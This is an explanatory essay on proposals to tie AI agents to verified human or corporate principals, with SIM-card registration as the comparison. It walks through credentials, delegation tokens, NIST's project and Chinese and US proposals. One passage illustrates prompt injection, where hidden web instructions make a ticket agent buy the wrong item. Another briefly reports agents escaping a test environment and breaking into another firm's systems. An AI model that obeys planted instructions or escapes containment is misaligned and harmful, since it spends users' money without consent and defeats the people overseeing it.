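# Should AI Agents Be Tied to Verified Human or Corporate Principals? The Proposals and the Evidence from SIM Registration

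## AI agents, principals and SIM registration: the terms and the argument

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods, posting messages or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Several governments, standards bodies and scholars propose principal binding, a technical or legal link from an agent's actions to an identified principal. SIM registration is a precedent of sorts. Most governments already require people to give a name, and sometimes prove it, before a prepaid SIM card will work, and some of those rules are more than twenty years old.

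The proposals are meant for cases like this invented one. A woman sells second-hand cameras on an online marketplace. An AI agent using the name Marlow messages her and agrees to pay £1,400 for a lens. It sends her a forged payment confirmation and the address of a parcel locker, and she posts the lens there. By the time she notices that no money has arrived, the locker is empty and Marlow has stopped replying. She still has all the messages but can't work out from them whose agent it was.

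*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a principal attribution failure, in which people know which agent was at fault but cannot trace it to an accountable principal. The paper describes three ways an organisation can cause this. Its agents may act through an account that several people share or that belongs to nobody. One agent may serve several people while the logs leave out who asked for which task. Or the organisation's identity systems may not connect agents to owners. The paper treats all three as gaps that mature standards can already close. That helps a company auditing its own software, but it does little for the seller, who cannot see anyone's logs and does not know whether a company is involved at all.

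### Identity proofing, authorisation, attribution and liability

Discussions of cases like this often run four things together, though any of them can be present while the others are missing.

Identity proofing means checking that a person or company is who it says it is before issuing a credential, which is a digitally signed statement that others can check. Suppose the firm that hosts Marlow properly checked its customer's passport when he opened his account. This doesn't help the seller, because none of Marlow's messages to her can be traced to the account.

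Authorisation is the principal's permission for the agent to act. It usually takes the form of delegation, a grant of limited, revocable authority. Marlow might have shown the seller a signed mandate to spend up to £1,500 on camera equipment. She could confirm that the signature was valid and the mandate still in force without knowing who held the signing key. Even a good record of a sale may not settle who bears the loss. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by agents, creates records of the information presented to each participant. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records don't help a person whose agent bought something they did not approve.

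Attribution means finding out whose agent took an action. The police might manage it here without a credential, using camera footage of the locker. Suppose the footage leads them to a man in Bristol, who admits that Marlow was his but says, truthfully, that he told it only to compare prices. The police have then attributed the action to his agent, but he did not authorise it, and nobody has yet decided whether he must pay.

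That last question is one of liability, the legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise answer for it. The man in Bristol could be liable, as could the firm that hosts the agent or the developer of the model. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the question as wide open where consumers are the victims. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that where the law should hold a human liable, it first has to identify that human. But liability can also exist without attribution. The marketplace owes the woman £1,400, whoever Marlow belonged to, if its terms promise to reimburse defrauded sellers.

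A binding rule mainly secures attribution. It requires identity proofing in advance and attaches the result to the agent, so that someone, though not necessarily the victim, can trace an act back to the person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for a national identity layer in China, would give each agent a credential showing that it has a verified principal without revealing who that is. The Ministry of Public Security would hold one part of the link to the real name, and a separate body would hold the other. Under such a scheme, the seller in Leeds would learn only that Marlow had an owner whom the authorities could find.

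### What SIM registration requires

A SIM card (subscriber identity module) is the chip that identifies a subscription to the mobile network. It doesn't prove who is using the phone. Whether the operator knew that person's name used to depend on how they paid. Customers on monthly contracts receive bills, so the operator usually runs a credit check and keeps their personal details. Prepaid customers have already paid, so the operator has no reason to keep theirs, as the campaign group Privacy International points out. Anyone could buy a card with cash, add credit and start calling. *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2020*, a study by Yongo and Theodorou (2020) for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, put the prepaid share at 73 per cent of SIM cards worldwide, with regional averages from 94 per cent in Africa to 21 per cent in North America.

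Under mandatory SIM registration, a prepaid SIM card works only once the operator has recorded or verified its user's identity. People who already own a card normally get a deadline to register, after which the operator disconnects any card that is still unregistered. The rules take three main forms, which differ in how much the operator has to check.

In the most common form of SIM registration, the operator only records details. A shop assistant copies them from the customer's identity document, and the company keeps them in case the authorities ask. Yongo and Theodorou counted 155 countries with a registration rule in January 2020, of which 126 worked this way. Another ten required operators to send the details to the government without waiting for a request. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) concedes that an operator or shop can hardly detect a stolen or forged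 document where there is no state database to check. Some countries have accepted a letter from an employer or a village elder instead of an identity document.

A stricter rule requires the operator to compare the customer's details with a state register, or with a credential such as a chip-based identity card. Nineteen of the 155 countries had such a rule in 2020. The check does not always involve biometrics. According to the GSMA's 2016 paper, operators in Ecuador and Rwanda checked people against the national identity register without them.

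The third form adds a fingerprint or face scan. Pakistan began in 2008 with paper registration, which proved unreliable. In 2014 it began requiring buyers of new cards to give a fingerprint, which the shop matched on the spot against the national database. After a terrorist attack that December, the government extended the check to cards already in use. Within three months operators had re-registered 108 million of them, and they disconnected 27 million. Nigeria also collected fingerprints and photographs, but as of 2016 it did not compare them with a national database, so they did not verify the buyer's name. A criminal with false papers could register under a false name, though the registry would then hold the criminal's own face and fingerprint.

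Several governments worked on this third form in 2026. In Indonesia, a new prepaid card stays inactive until its buyer has registered with biometrics, and Biometric Update's *Indonesia mandates biometric SIM registration* reports a limit of three numbers per person with each operator. The face check became compulsory on 1 July. By the middle of that month, the ministry had counted 9.3 million registrations since January, most of them after April, according to ID Tech Wire's *Indonesia reports 9.3 million biometric SIM registrations* (2026). South Korea set 6 July as the start of its own face check for new numbers, though Asia Business Daily notes that customers may use a mobile identity card or a same-day residence document instead. In October, Papua New Guinea was finalising rules to tie SIM cards to its digital identity, SevisPass, with a twelve-month transition, according to Macdonald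 (2026), in *PNG finalizes rules linking SIM cards to SevisPass digital ID*. India's final rules of August specify how phone companies must confirm who a user is, but Hindustan Times' *Government scraps plan for shared biometric database of telecom users* (2026) reports that the government dropped the planned shared database.

Even a carefully checked registry can name someone other than the user, and sometimes the rules allow or require it. Indonesians under 17 must register with the identity and biometrics of the head of their household. In countries where many people lack identity documents, a husband may register a SIM card for his wife. According to the GSMA's 2016 paper, he is then liable for the phone, while the user's identity remains unknown. In the following sections, a nominee registrant is a person like him, whose name is on a registration that someone else uses. In Chad, by contrast,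 a person without identity documents registers in their own name and bears the liability, and someone with documents vouches for them.

### How many countries have such rules, and why

The latest count, a 2024/25 survey by the consumer technology site Comparitech, found SIM registration rules in more than 160 countries and biometric requirements in just over 35. GSMA's *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users* gave a figure of around 90 countries in 2016, and GSMA counted 155 less than four years later. Some of that increase probably reflects more thorough counting, because Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*, which starts with South Africa in 2002, lists only a handful of new national laws between those two dates.

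Cullen International's *19 EU countries mandate the registration of prepaid customers* (2025) found that 19 of the 28 European countries it studied require the registration of prepaid customers, with proposals pending in Latvia and Malta. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand have no such rule. Mauritius, which Privacy International lists among the early adopters, withdrew its requirement in December 2024 and told operators to delete the photographs they had stored.

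Governments have mostly justified SIM registration as a way to fight crime, though the kind of crime has changed. In 2006, Senegal and Mauritius cited fraud and crime in general. Ten years later, the concern was terrorism. Poland banned anonymous cards shortly before it hosted a NATO summit and World Youth Day, and Belgium banned them in a package of laws that followed attacks there. Recent rules mainly target scams. The Korea Times (2025) reported that South Korea's science ministry wants to root out illegally registered handsets that scammers use and stop criminals from opening numbers with stolen identities. Some governments have also hoped to reduce spam or verify users' ages.

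Mexico is making its third attempt at SIM registration, having introduced it in 2009, repealed it in 2012 and legislated again in 2021. Hogan Lovells' *Mobile line registration in Mexico* explains that guidelines from December 2025 now require operators to link every mobile line to its customer or end user. The regulator says it aims "to eliminate the anonymity" behind fraud and extortion, as quoted in Gringo Gazette's *Cell Phone Registration Deadline Extended*. Phone companies keep the name and identity number, and the authorities may request them when someone has used a line in a crime, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico extends cell phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered*.

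These statements draw on two ideas, that a name helps the police catch people and that people will hold back if they know the police have their name. President Marcos of the Philippines appealed to both when he signed his country's law in 2022, promising tools to resolve crimes and "a strong deterrence" against committing them. The operators' association, the GSMA, has never accepted the link with crime, and its *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* calls it "perceived but unproven".

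### The argument for mandatory binding

SIM registration and principal binding are comparable because each attaches a verified name to a cheap and plentiful means of acting at a distance. A fraudster can use a prepaid SIM card to call a stranger, or an agent to bargain with one. The victim sees a phone number or an agent's name, which the fraudster can later discard. Agents are far cheaper than SIM cards, and Arbel and colleagues reckon that starting a new copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or setting up a corporate one. Both policies tie the SIM card or agent to something scarcer, a person whose identity has been checked. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes the aim as making agents cheap to create but hard to attribute incorrectly.

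The case for making binding compulsory, as opposed to offering credentials to those who want them, rests on four premises.

1. **Accountability for agents requires a named principal.** *Binding Agent ID* (2025) states this most firmly. It contrasts a model in which agents bear responsibility themselves, which would imply legal personhood, with one in which they are tools tied to a person or organisation. Only the tool model is practicable for now, it argues, because AI has no legal standing and agency law attributes an agent's acts to its principal.
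2. **People who can be named do less harm, or more often answer for it.** This is the claim about deterrence and detection that governments made for SIM cards.
3. **The registry will name the right person, because evasion is costly.** If borrowing, buying or stealing someone else's registration is cheap, the people whom the rule is meant to reach will do that.
4. **The losses of access and privacy are smaller than the gain.** A compulsory rule also falls on people who have done nothing wrong, including those who cannot prove who they are and those with good reason not to say.

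Applied to the sale in Leeds, the argument depends on four linked premises. First, the seller can get her money back only if someone can name Marlow's principal. Second, if the man in Bristol had known that his name was on file, he would have decided against the fraud or would now be facing a claim. Third, the name on file would be his, not that of a student who had rented him a verified account for £20. Fourth, the benefit to sellers like her would outweigh the trouble and exposure that registration imposed on everyone else who uses an agent.

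## How a credential ties an agent's action to a person or company

Principal binding depends on a chain of records that different parties make and keep. One record identifies the principal, and others show what the agent may do and what it did. An investigator must be able to follow them from the agent's act back to the principal. Websites and company networks have long used most of the techniques involved to log people in and to let one program act for another.

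### A $200 purchase, link by link

Suppose Ruth, a teacher in Ohio, wants two seats for a Saturday concert and lets her AI agent spend up to $200 on them. Her agent delegates the purchase to a ticket agent run by another firm. On Tuesday afternoon, the ticket agent buys two non-refundable seats for $188, but they are for Friday.

The chain began months earlier with identity proofing. Ruth showed an identity company her driving licence, and the company compared her face with the photograph. It keeps her name, the licence number and a record of the check. If the principal were a business, the identity company would look it up in a register and check that the applicant may act for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes general guidelines on digital identity. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed filings to a NIST inquiry on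 agent security and found a consensus that these guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

Ruth's phone then created two matching keys, which are long numbers. The private key stays on the phone and makes signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. The identity company issued a credential, a signed statement that the holder of this public key is a verified adult with the reference number 7731. Ruth keeps the credential on her phone, and the company keeps the record that connects 7731 with her name.

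The user then delegates authority to the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a way to do this with OpenID Connect, a protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user logs in to a provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token that authorises the agent to carry out tasks for them. Ruth's token contains her agent's public key and allows the agent to buy event tickets for at most $200 before midnight on Thursday. The firm that hosts her agent stores the token, and the login provider keeps a record of the registration.

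When Ruth's agent brings in the ticket agent, it issues a narrower token, for at most $190 and only until Wednesday. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login protocol, requires each handover to reduce the scope, so that no agent passes on more authority than it has, and recommends time limits. However, this rule does not limit total spending. Ruth's agent could give two ticket agents $150 each, and they could spend $300 between them even though each token is narrower than her own. Someone, probably the payment company, also has to keep a running total.

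The ticket agent signs the order with its own private key and attaches both tokens and Ruth's credential. Its signature covers the seats, the price and the time, so nobody can alter the order afterwards without invalidating the signature. The seller verifies every signature back to the identity company, checks the order against the limits and expiry dates, and checks whether anyone has cancelled a token. It then stores the order with its attachments. The seller now knows that a verified adult is behind the order, but not her name.

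Three firms now hold separate logs. The host of Ruth's agent has her messages and the agent's steps. The ticket agent's operator has the instruction that agent received and the searches that followed. The seller has the order. An investigator needs all three logs to reconstruct the full sequence of events, and the firms have no particular reason to keep them for the same length of time.

Ruth can revoke her token at any time, and the identity company can revoke her credential, but revocation only works if the seller checks for it. A seller that downloads the list of revoked tokens once an hour may accept an order almost an hour after Ruth has revoked hers. Several companies told NIST that agents need revocation at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute.

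Ruth sees the date on the tickets and asks her payment company to reverse the charge. The seller says the order was valid. Ruth had told her agent "Saturday" in a chat message, but neither token contains a date.

| Party | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket seller | The ticket agent's key signed an order for two Friday seats at $188, within the limits and before the expiry date, for a verified adult | That Ruth wanted Friday, or who she is |
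| Ticket agent's operator | What instruction came from Ruth's agent, under that agent's signature | What Ruth had told her own agent |
| Host of Ruth's agent | What Ruth typed and what her agent passed on, if others trust its log | That nobody has edited the log |
| Identity company | That it issued credential 7731 after checking Ruth's licence and face | That Ruth herself was using her phone, or anything about tickets |
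| Ruth | That her token covered only event tickets, up to $200 | That she asked for Saturday, unless she has a copy of the chat or the host supplies its log |

The seller has the better evidence about authority. If Ruth's token had specified Saturday, the seller's check would have stopped the sale. The logs can also show where the mistake happened. If the signed instruction to the ticket agent specified Saturday, the ticket agent got it wrong, and if the instruction left out the date, Ruth's agent did. These records don't settle who must bear the $188, but they give whoever decides some evidence. In comments that Kotz summarises for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, two industry coalitions asked NIST for records of this sort, calling for "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution".

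Nobody has needed the identity company so far, because the payment company knows who Ruth is and she is answering her messages. The last link, looking up the principal, matters when the principal has disappeared. The seller would then give the reference number 7731 to the police or a court, and the identity company would have to release the name. The technology does not determine who may demand the name or on what grounds.

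### What the competing designs bind

Proposals for agent identity differ in what they attach the credential to, and some do not link it to a person. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) sketched identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developers and deployer. The deployer, the firm that offers the agent to users, would add the identifier to the agent's outputs.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) made the idea more precise. It describes an ID that contains an identifier for one instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation with a model, and attributes that others might want to know. These can include safety test results, the instance's instructions, and any other instances that it created or that created it. With such an ID, the seller could tell the copy of the ticket agent that served Ruth from thousands of others running the same software. Standards writers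 have often blurred this distinction between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the issue came up again at the 2026 San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these IDs to the numbers an operating system uses to track running programs, which let an administrator stop one program without stopping the others. IDs could also help investigators reconstruct a harmful task that an agent had split among several sub-agents. But an instance ID identifies a principal only if its attributes include one and someone has checked the entry. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that agents can generate cryptographically without a central provider. This method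 guarantees that no two agents share an identifier, but it doesn't by itself show who owns them.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes using a delegation token to tie an agent to a user's grant of authority. This is practical because websites already run most of the systems it needs. The weak point is the account from which the user issues the token, because someone who opened an account under a false name can still issue a token that passes every technical check. The design therefore secures the delegation from user to agent but relies on the login provider to establish who the user is.

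*Binding Agent ID* proposes a system meant to prove that the right person was operating the agent. The user passes an identity check and registers on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. The agent's identifier combines the user's ID with hashes of the agent's program and settings, which are short codes that change whenever the data behind them changes. An altered agent therefore no longer matches its identifier.

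The device's camera then captures the operator's face, which software reduces to a list of 128 numbers. The system compares this list with the stored one by calculating their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for similar faces, and accepts the match if the result reaches a set threshold. The agent sends the merchant a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the match succeeded without revealing the data behind it. Each later step produces another proof that includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a step unnoticed.

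The face check's formula is also satisfied if someone enters the stored face twice, so the proof is useful only if the device supplies a fresh picture from its camera. Even then, it cannot show that the person in front of the camera is the one instructing the agent.

*Binding Agent ID* also reports that registering a user on an Ethereum-type test network took 390,325 gas, the unit in which such networks charge for computation. Registering an agent took 507,763, roughly 24 times the 21,000 that a plain transfer of ether needed at the time. Updating or removing an agent took about 125,000 each. A person with one long-lived assistant could accept that, but Ruth's ticket agent might exist for four minutes, and its operator might start thousands a day. The paper also reports that verifying a proof takes milliseconds. Producing such a proof usually takes far more computation, and that work falls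 on the agent's side.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would tie each identity to a security chip whose key the owner cannot copy or move. A registry would allow at most one identity per device, so an operator who wanted a thousand top-grade identities would have to buy a thousand devices. This would make mass registration expensive, even though anyone can copy the agent software itself. Agents without such hardware could still join at the lowest of five trust levels.

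But identifying a chip does not identify the agent's principal. The draft describes human operators as "accommodated but not required" and compares the registry to a birth certificate office. USB security keys, which shops sell for cash, qualify for the second-highest level. The seller in Ruth's case would learn that the same device was behind two orders, but not whose it was. The April version of the draft expired on 16 October 2026.

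The design closest to SIM registration uses SIM technology. An eSIM is a SIM profile that a mobile operator installs remotely on a chip in the device. Barros (2025), in *Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, suggests that operators could issue eSIM profiles to agents, which have no chip of their own, and keep the profiles in secure hardware in their data centres. To check an agent's identity, a service sends it a random challenge. The agent forwards the challenge to the operator, whose hardware computes the reply with a secret key. The agent never holds the key, so a thief cannot get it by copying the agent's files, but someone who took over the agent's connection might still obtain replies. The operator can also switch off the identity centrally.

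Barros presents the idea as a concept, with companies as the intended customers, and notes that no existing standard covers SIM profiles for software. A correct reply to the challenge shows only that the operator recognises the agent, and anyone who wanted a name would have to ask for the operator's customer records. If operators sold agent profiles to the public as they sell prepaid cards, those records would be only as reliable as SIM registration, which in most countries, as of 2020, involved no check against a state register.

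### Where the chain breaks

Many organisations have not built the chain at all. Their agents use an API key, a kind of password that gives one program access to another, and several agents often share the same key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared keys and that only 21.9 per cent treat agents as separate identities. The paper takes both figures from an earlier source and gives no sample size, so the decimals suggest more precision than is justified. The figures also cover only organisations, so they may not apply to agents that individuals run at home.

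How much a shared key matters depends on whom the agents serve. If a retailer runs fifty purchasing agents on one key, outsiders can still trace an order to the retailer, which may be all they need. But if the firm behind the ticket agent serves ten thousand customers on one key, the seller can use its log to trace an order only to the firm. To tell Ruth's order from the rest, the seller would need the firm's own records, if the firm keeps them.

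Individuals create a similar gap when they give an agent their own password. The login then looks like Ruth's own, and the website has no sign that an agent is involved. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* calls this a common pattern and says that businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of exploring agent authenticators that link to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

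A stolen token is worse than a missing name, because the chain then leads to an innocent person. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST says that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. If someone copied Ruth's token from such a file, the records would show a valid order from her agent. One remedy is a token that works only with a private key held by the rightful agent, so that a thief would need the key as well. Short expiry times also limit the damage. In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

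Sub-agents are the least settled part technically. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth, the standard underlying OpenID Connect, handles a single handover of authority well, but the industry has no deployed standard for verifying a chain of handovers. Without one, the easy course is for the ticket agent to borrow the token of Ruth's agent. The seller's record then shows that Ruth's agent bought Friday seats and does not mention the firm that made the mistake. Ruth is still traceable, which would satisfy a rule that only requires a principal, but anyone trying to work out which company should pay would start with the wrong one.

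Instructions planted by outsiders are harder to deal with, because they can succeed even when every link works correctly. Suppose the ticket agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to buy a $185 parking pass instead. This is prompt injection, in which material an agent was only supposed to read takes over its behaviour. The agent signs the order with its own key, and the token is worded so loosely that the pass counts as an event ticket. All the signatures are valid and lead to Ruth, who does not know who wrote the instructions. The spending limit caps her loss at $190.

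The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST, proposes limiting an agent's authority to the purpose its user declared and tying every agent to a unique human being under a pseudonym. A planted instruction could still confuse the agent, but the agent would not gain permission to do anything outside that purpose. The comment reports "near-perfect injection resistance on standardized benchmarks". The approach would also rule out the parking pass if Ruth's declared purpose was to buy two concert seats. It would do less against hidden text that steered the agent to overpriced seats at the right concert, because she authorised buying seats there.

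The agent could instead ask Ruth to approve every purchase, which would also leave a record of her consent. NIST warned in an August post against relying on this too much. Attackers already send people repeated login requests until they approve one to make them stop, and an agent that asks permission all day can teach its user the same habit. If Ruth taps "allow" forty times a day, her approvals are poor evidence that she read the requests.

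### NIST's project on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. The concept paper, released in February and open for comment until 2 April, proposes linking specific user identities to agents, so that delegation stays under control and someone remains accountable for what automated systems do. It consists largely of questions, including how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's where a person has to approve an action. It also asks about non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that nobody can later deny an action, and how to trace such evidence back to a human authorisation.

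The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). One came from the identity company Spruce Systems (2026), which wants every working agent to have a unique identifier within its operating environment. The environment would supply the agent's identity along with its storage and computing power. This would help a company tell its own agents apart, but an identifier that is unique within one company's systems is of little use to a ticket seller outside them.

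The center has since released a summary of the comments and is reviewing further feedback as it arrives, according to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The August post, which also draws on the comments, goes further than the February questions on human authority. It says that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". The words "or system" mean that an agent could be tied only to another piece of software, whose owner someone would still have to find. In October NIST added a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The demonstration project was still being planned in November.

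There is little evidence yet on how well any of these schemes work in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in its November update that it was too early to tell whether identity frameworks for agents would be effective or practical at scale. NIST's first results will come from the easier setting, because Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to agents inside organisations that control both the agents and the systems they use. Later work may cover external agents from untrusted sources, such as Marlow, the agent that cheated the camera seller in Leeds.

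## What current laws and proposals would require

The designs described so far are all voluntary. The man behind Marlow would skip the credential, and a marketplace may not want to turn customers away by insisting on one. A law could require him to have a credential and the marketplace to check for it. China has a policy document on AI agents, the US Senate has a bill and Delaware has a draft bill, while several legal scholars have proposed stricter rules. The European Union has already enacted a registration duty for suppliers of certain AI systems, but it does not identify the systems' users.

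An ordinary SIM registration law can be summarized by who must register, whose identity is recorded, who can see it, what people may not do without registering, and whether the rule is in force. The schemes for AI agents are harder to summarize this way, and most of them record the identity of someone other than the agent's user.

### China's Opinions and identity codes

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's planning commission and its industry ministry jointly issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Chinese ministries use such opinions to set a direction for officials and companies. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. In an item on registration, the agencies ask officials to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms".

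Such a platform would manage agents' digital identities, help people search for agents and let developers declare what an agent can do. It would also answer enquiries about an agent's developer, operation, protocols and certificates. That list does not include the person the agent acts for. If Marlow were on the platform, the camera seller might learn which company wrote the software, but she would be no closer to identifying the man in Bristol. The academic paper *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* goes much further than the Opinions, proposing a design that would tie every agent to a verified principal.

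Other passages deal more directly with accountability but do not require registration. They require that users keep the final say over what an agent does and that agents stay within the authority users give them. They also recommend that officials explore blockchain records to make agents' behaviour traceable in important settings, and that industry bodies set up voluntary credit ratings for companies in the agent business.

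Regulators cannot yet enforce the Opinions as law. Geopolitechs sums up the Opinions' approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The commentary accompanying the translation states that sensitive sectors and key industries "will face filing requirements, testing, product recalls". But under the text itself, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators must first decide which uses of agents to permit in those sectors, and then apply such measures in line with existing laws and standards. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. The provisions on registration and governance contain no general duty to register and no penalty for running an unregistered agent. A Chinese company may still have duties under older rules, such as filing generative AI models.

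A series of Chinese technical documents, GB/Z 185-2026, would give each agent one identity code. The prefix GB/Z marks guidance, while mandatory standards carry the prefix GB, so running an agent without a code is not in itself illegal. The government would need a mandatory standard or a regulation to make the codes compulsory. The Opinions support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and those sectors would be a natural place to begin. Even a compulsory code would identify only the agent, unless the issuer also checked the applicant's identity.

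### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. It is mainly a competition bill. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who would rather shop through her own agent than through Amazon's Alexa. Under the draft, Amazon would have to give her agent access through a dedicated interface, on the same terms as her. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

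The June version of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* covers online services that had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. These services can be social networks, shops, personal finance services or AI services. A smaller ticket site, such as the one that sold Ruth her Friday seats, would not have to admit agents or ask whether their providers had registered.

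Anyone who operates or offers a consumer's agent must register, expressly including a user who runs an agent only for herself. If Ruth downloaded a model, ran it on her laptop and sent it to shop on a large marketplace through the new interface, she would first have to register with a federal agency. She would also owe herself a provider's duties, including taking reasonable measures to stop her agent from harming her.

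The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, in which they vouch for themselves. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft requires providers to register before getting access to a platform, but the evaluation can come later, so a provider could apparently operate for six months before anyone verifies its claims. Self-attestation resembles the weaker kind of SIM registration, in which a shop writes down what the customer tells it.

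According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, providers would also have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The June draft contains no such clause. The nearest provision would require the FTC to write rules ensuring that a request for access on a user's behalf is "a verifiable request". Another would require NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying the agent's identity and registration status. The summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, does not mention a check on the user either. The FTC might decide that a request is verifiable only if someone has checked the user's identity, but the draft leaves that choice to the agency.

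In most cases, then, an agent could be traced only as far as the user's account. A bank already knows its customers' names, so an agent acting on a bank account would have an identifiable principal. But a social network that lets people sign up with an email address would know no more about them than it does now.

The provisions on records also show that the bill is meant to protect users. An agent must keep real-time records of its actions and make them available to its user, except for any that the user has told it to delete. This is a sensible safeguard against a disloyal agent but nearly useless against a dishonest user, because Marlow's owner could tell Marlow to delete the log of the camera sale. Even if the log were kept, the draft would give the seller no right to see it. The draft also does not specify who may consult the FTC's register, though platforms would need to confirm that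 a provider is on it.

Ruth would gain more from the limits on sub-delegation. Her agent would need her express, specific and revocable permission to pass her authority to another company's agent, such as the ticket agent, and the second agent would owe her the same duties as the first. The wording seems to cover only agents that another organisation operates, so her provider could probably split the job among fifty copies of its own software without asking her.

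An agent whose provider has not registered may not use the dedicated interface. Warner's office describes this as a rule that only registered agents could access large platforms, but the draft only lets a platform turn unregistered agents away. An agent can also reach a platform by controlling a user's browser, so that it appears to be the user. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill does not deal with such agents. Marlow probably worked this way, sending its messages from an ordinary account. It might not count as a consumer's agent under the draft's definition, which covers only software that acts in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

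Companies that want to do business openly would have good reason to comply, because the FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking its duties and would count every affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Goodman doubts the technology is ready, because nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent did something. She also worries about who would run the register, now that the Supreme Court has upheld the President's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

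Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Senate records show that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it later that month. If Congress passed it on the terms of the June draft, it would take effect within a year. The firm's summary of the introduced version lists access rights, platform duties, duties of loyalty and FTC registration as the main parts, and does not mention checking the user's identity. The bill does not settle who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. Under the June draft, several agencies would form a working group to propose ways to keep agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes from harming businesses and the government.

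In *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the senator promises an "FTC registry for trusted AI agents". On the day of the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Warner cited the incident when he presented the bill. But the registry would not have covered those agents, because they were not shopping or posting for a consumer. People learned whose agents they were because OpenAI reported it.

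### A duty to show credentials and a duty to check them

Arbel and colleagues propose something much closer to SIM registration. AI agents that take economically significant actions would have to act through a registered "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. This is partly so that the law can hold AI systems themselves to account. The company's human owners would have to be identifiable, and businesses and platforms would have to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it, much as bank customers must produce identification and banks must check it.

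A national registry would hold each company's ownership details and the public keys of the agents that may act for it. It could also record limits on each agent, such as permission to trade only one type of asset, up to $10,000, until a set date. The other party's software would check the agent's signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, and a deal outside the limits would fail. Browsers already verify websites' identities by a similar method billions of times a day.

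The other party would normally see the company but not its owner. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop can tell that the card is valid but the bank withholds the customer's name unless legal process requires disclosure. A person who buys something without an agent would face no new checks.

They do not expect the market alone to produce this result, although many businesses would want to know that they could recover their money. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no chance to ask for a credential, and some agents will present false ones. In an illegal sale, both sides may prefer to stay anonymous. An honest business may also avoid asking questions, since checks cost money and could drive customers away. They therefore suggest penalties for both sides of a transaction. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. Unregistered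 agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and presenting a forged credential could be a crime.

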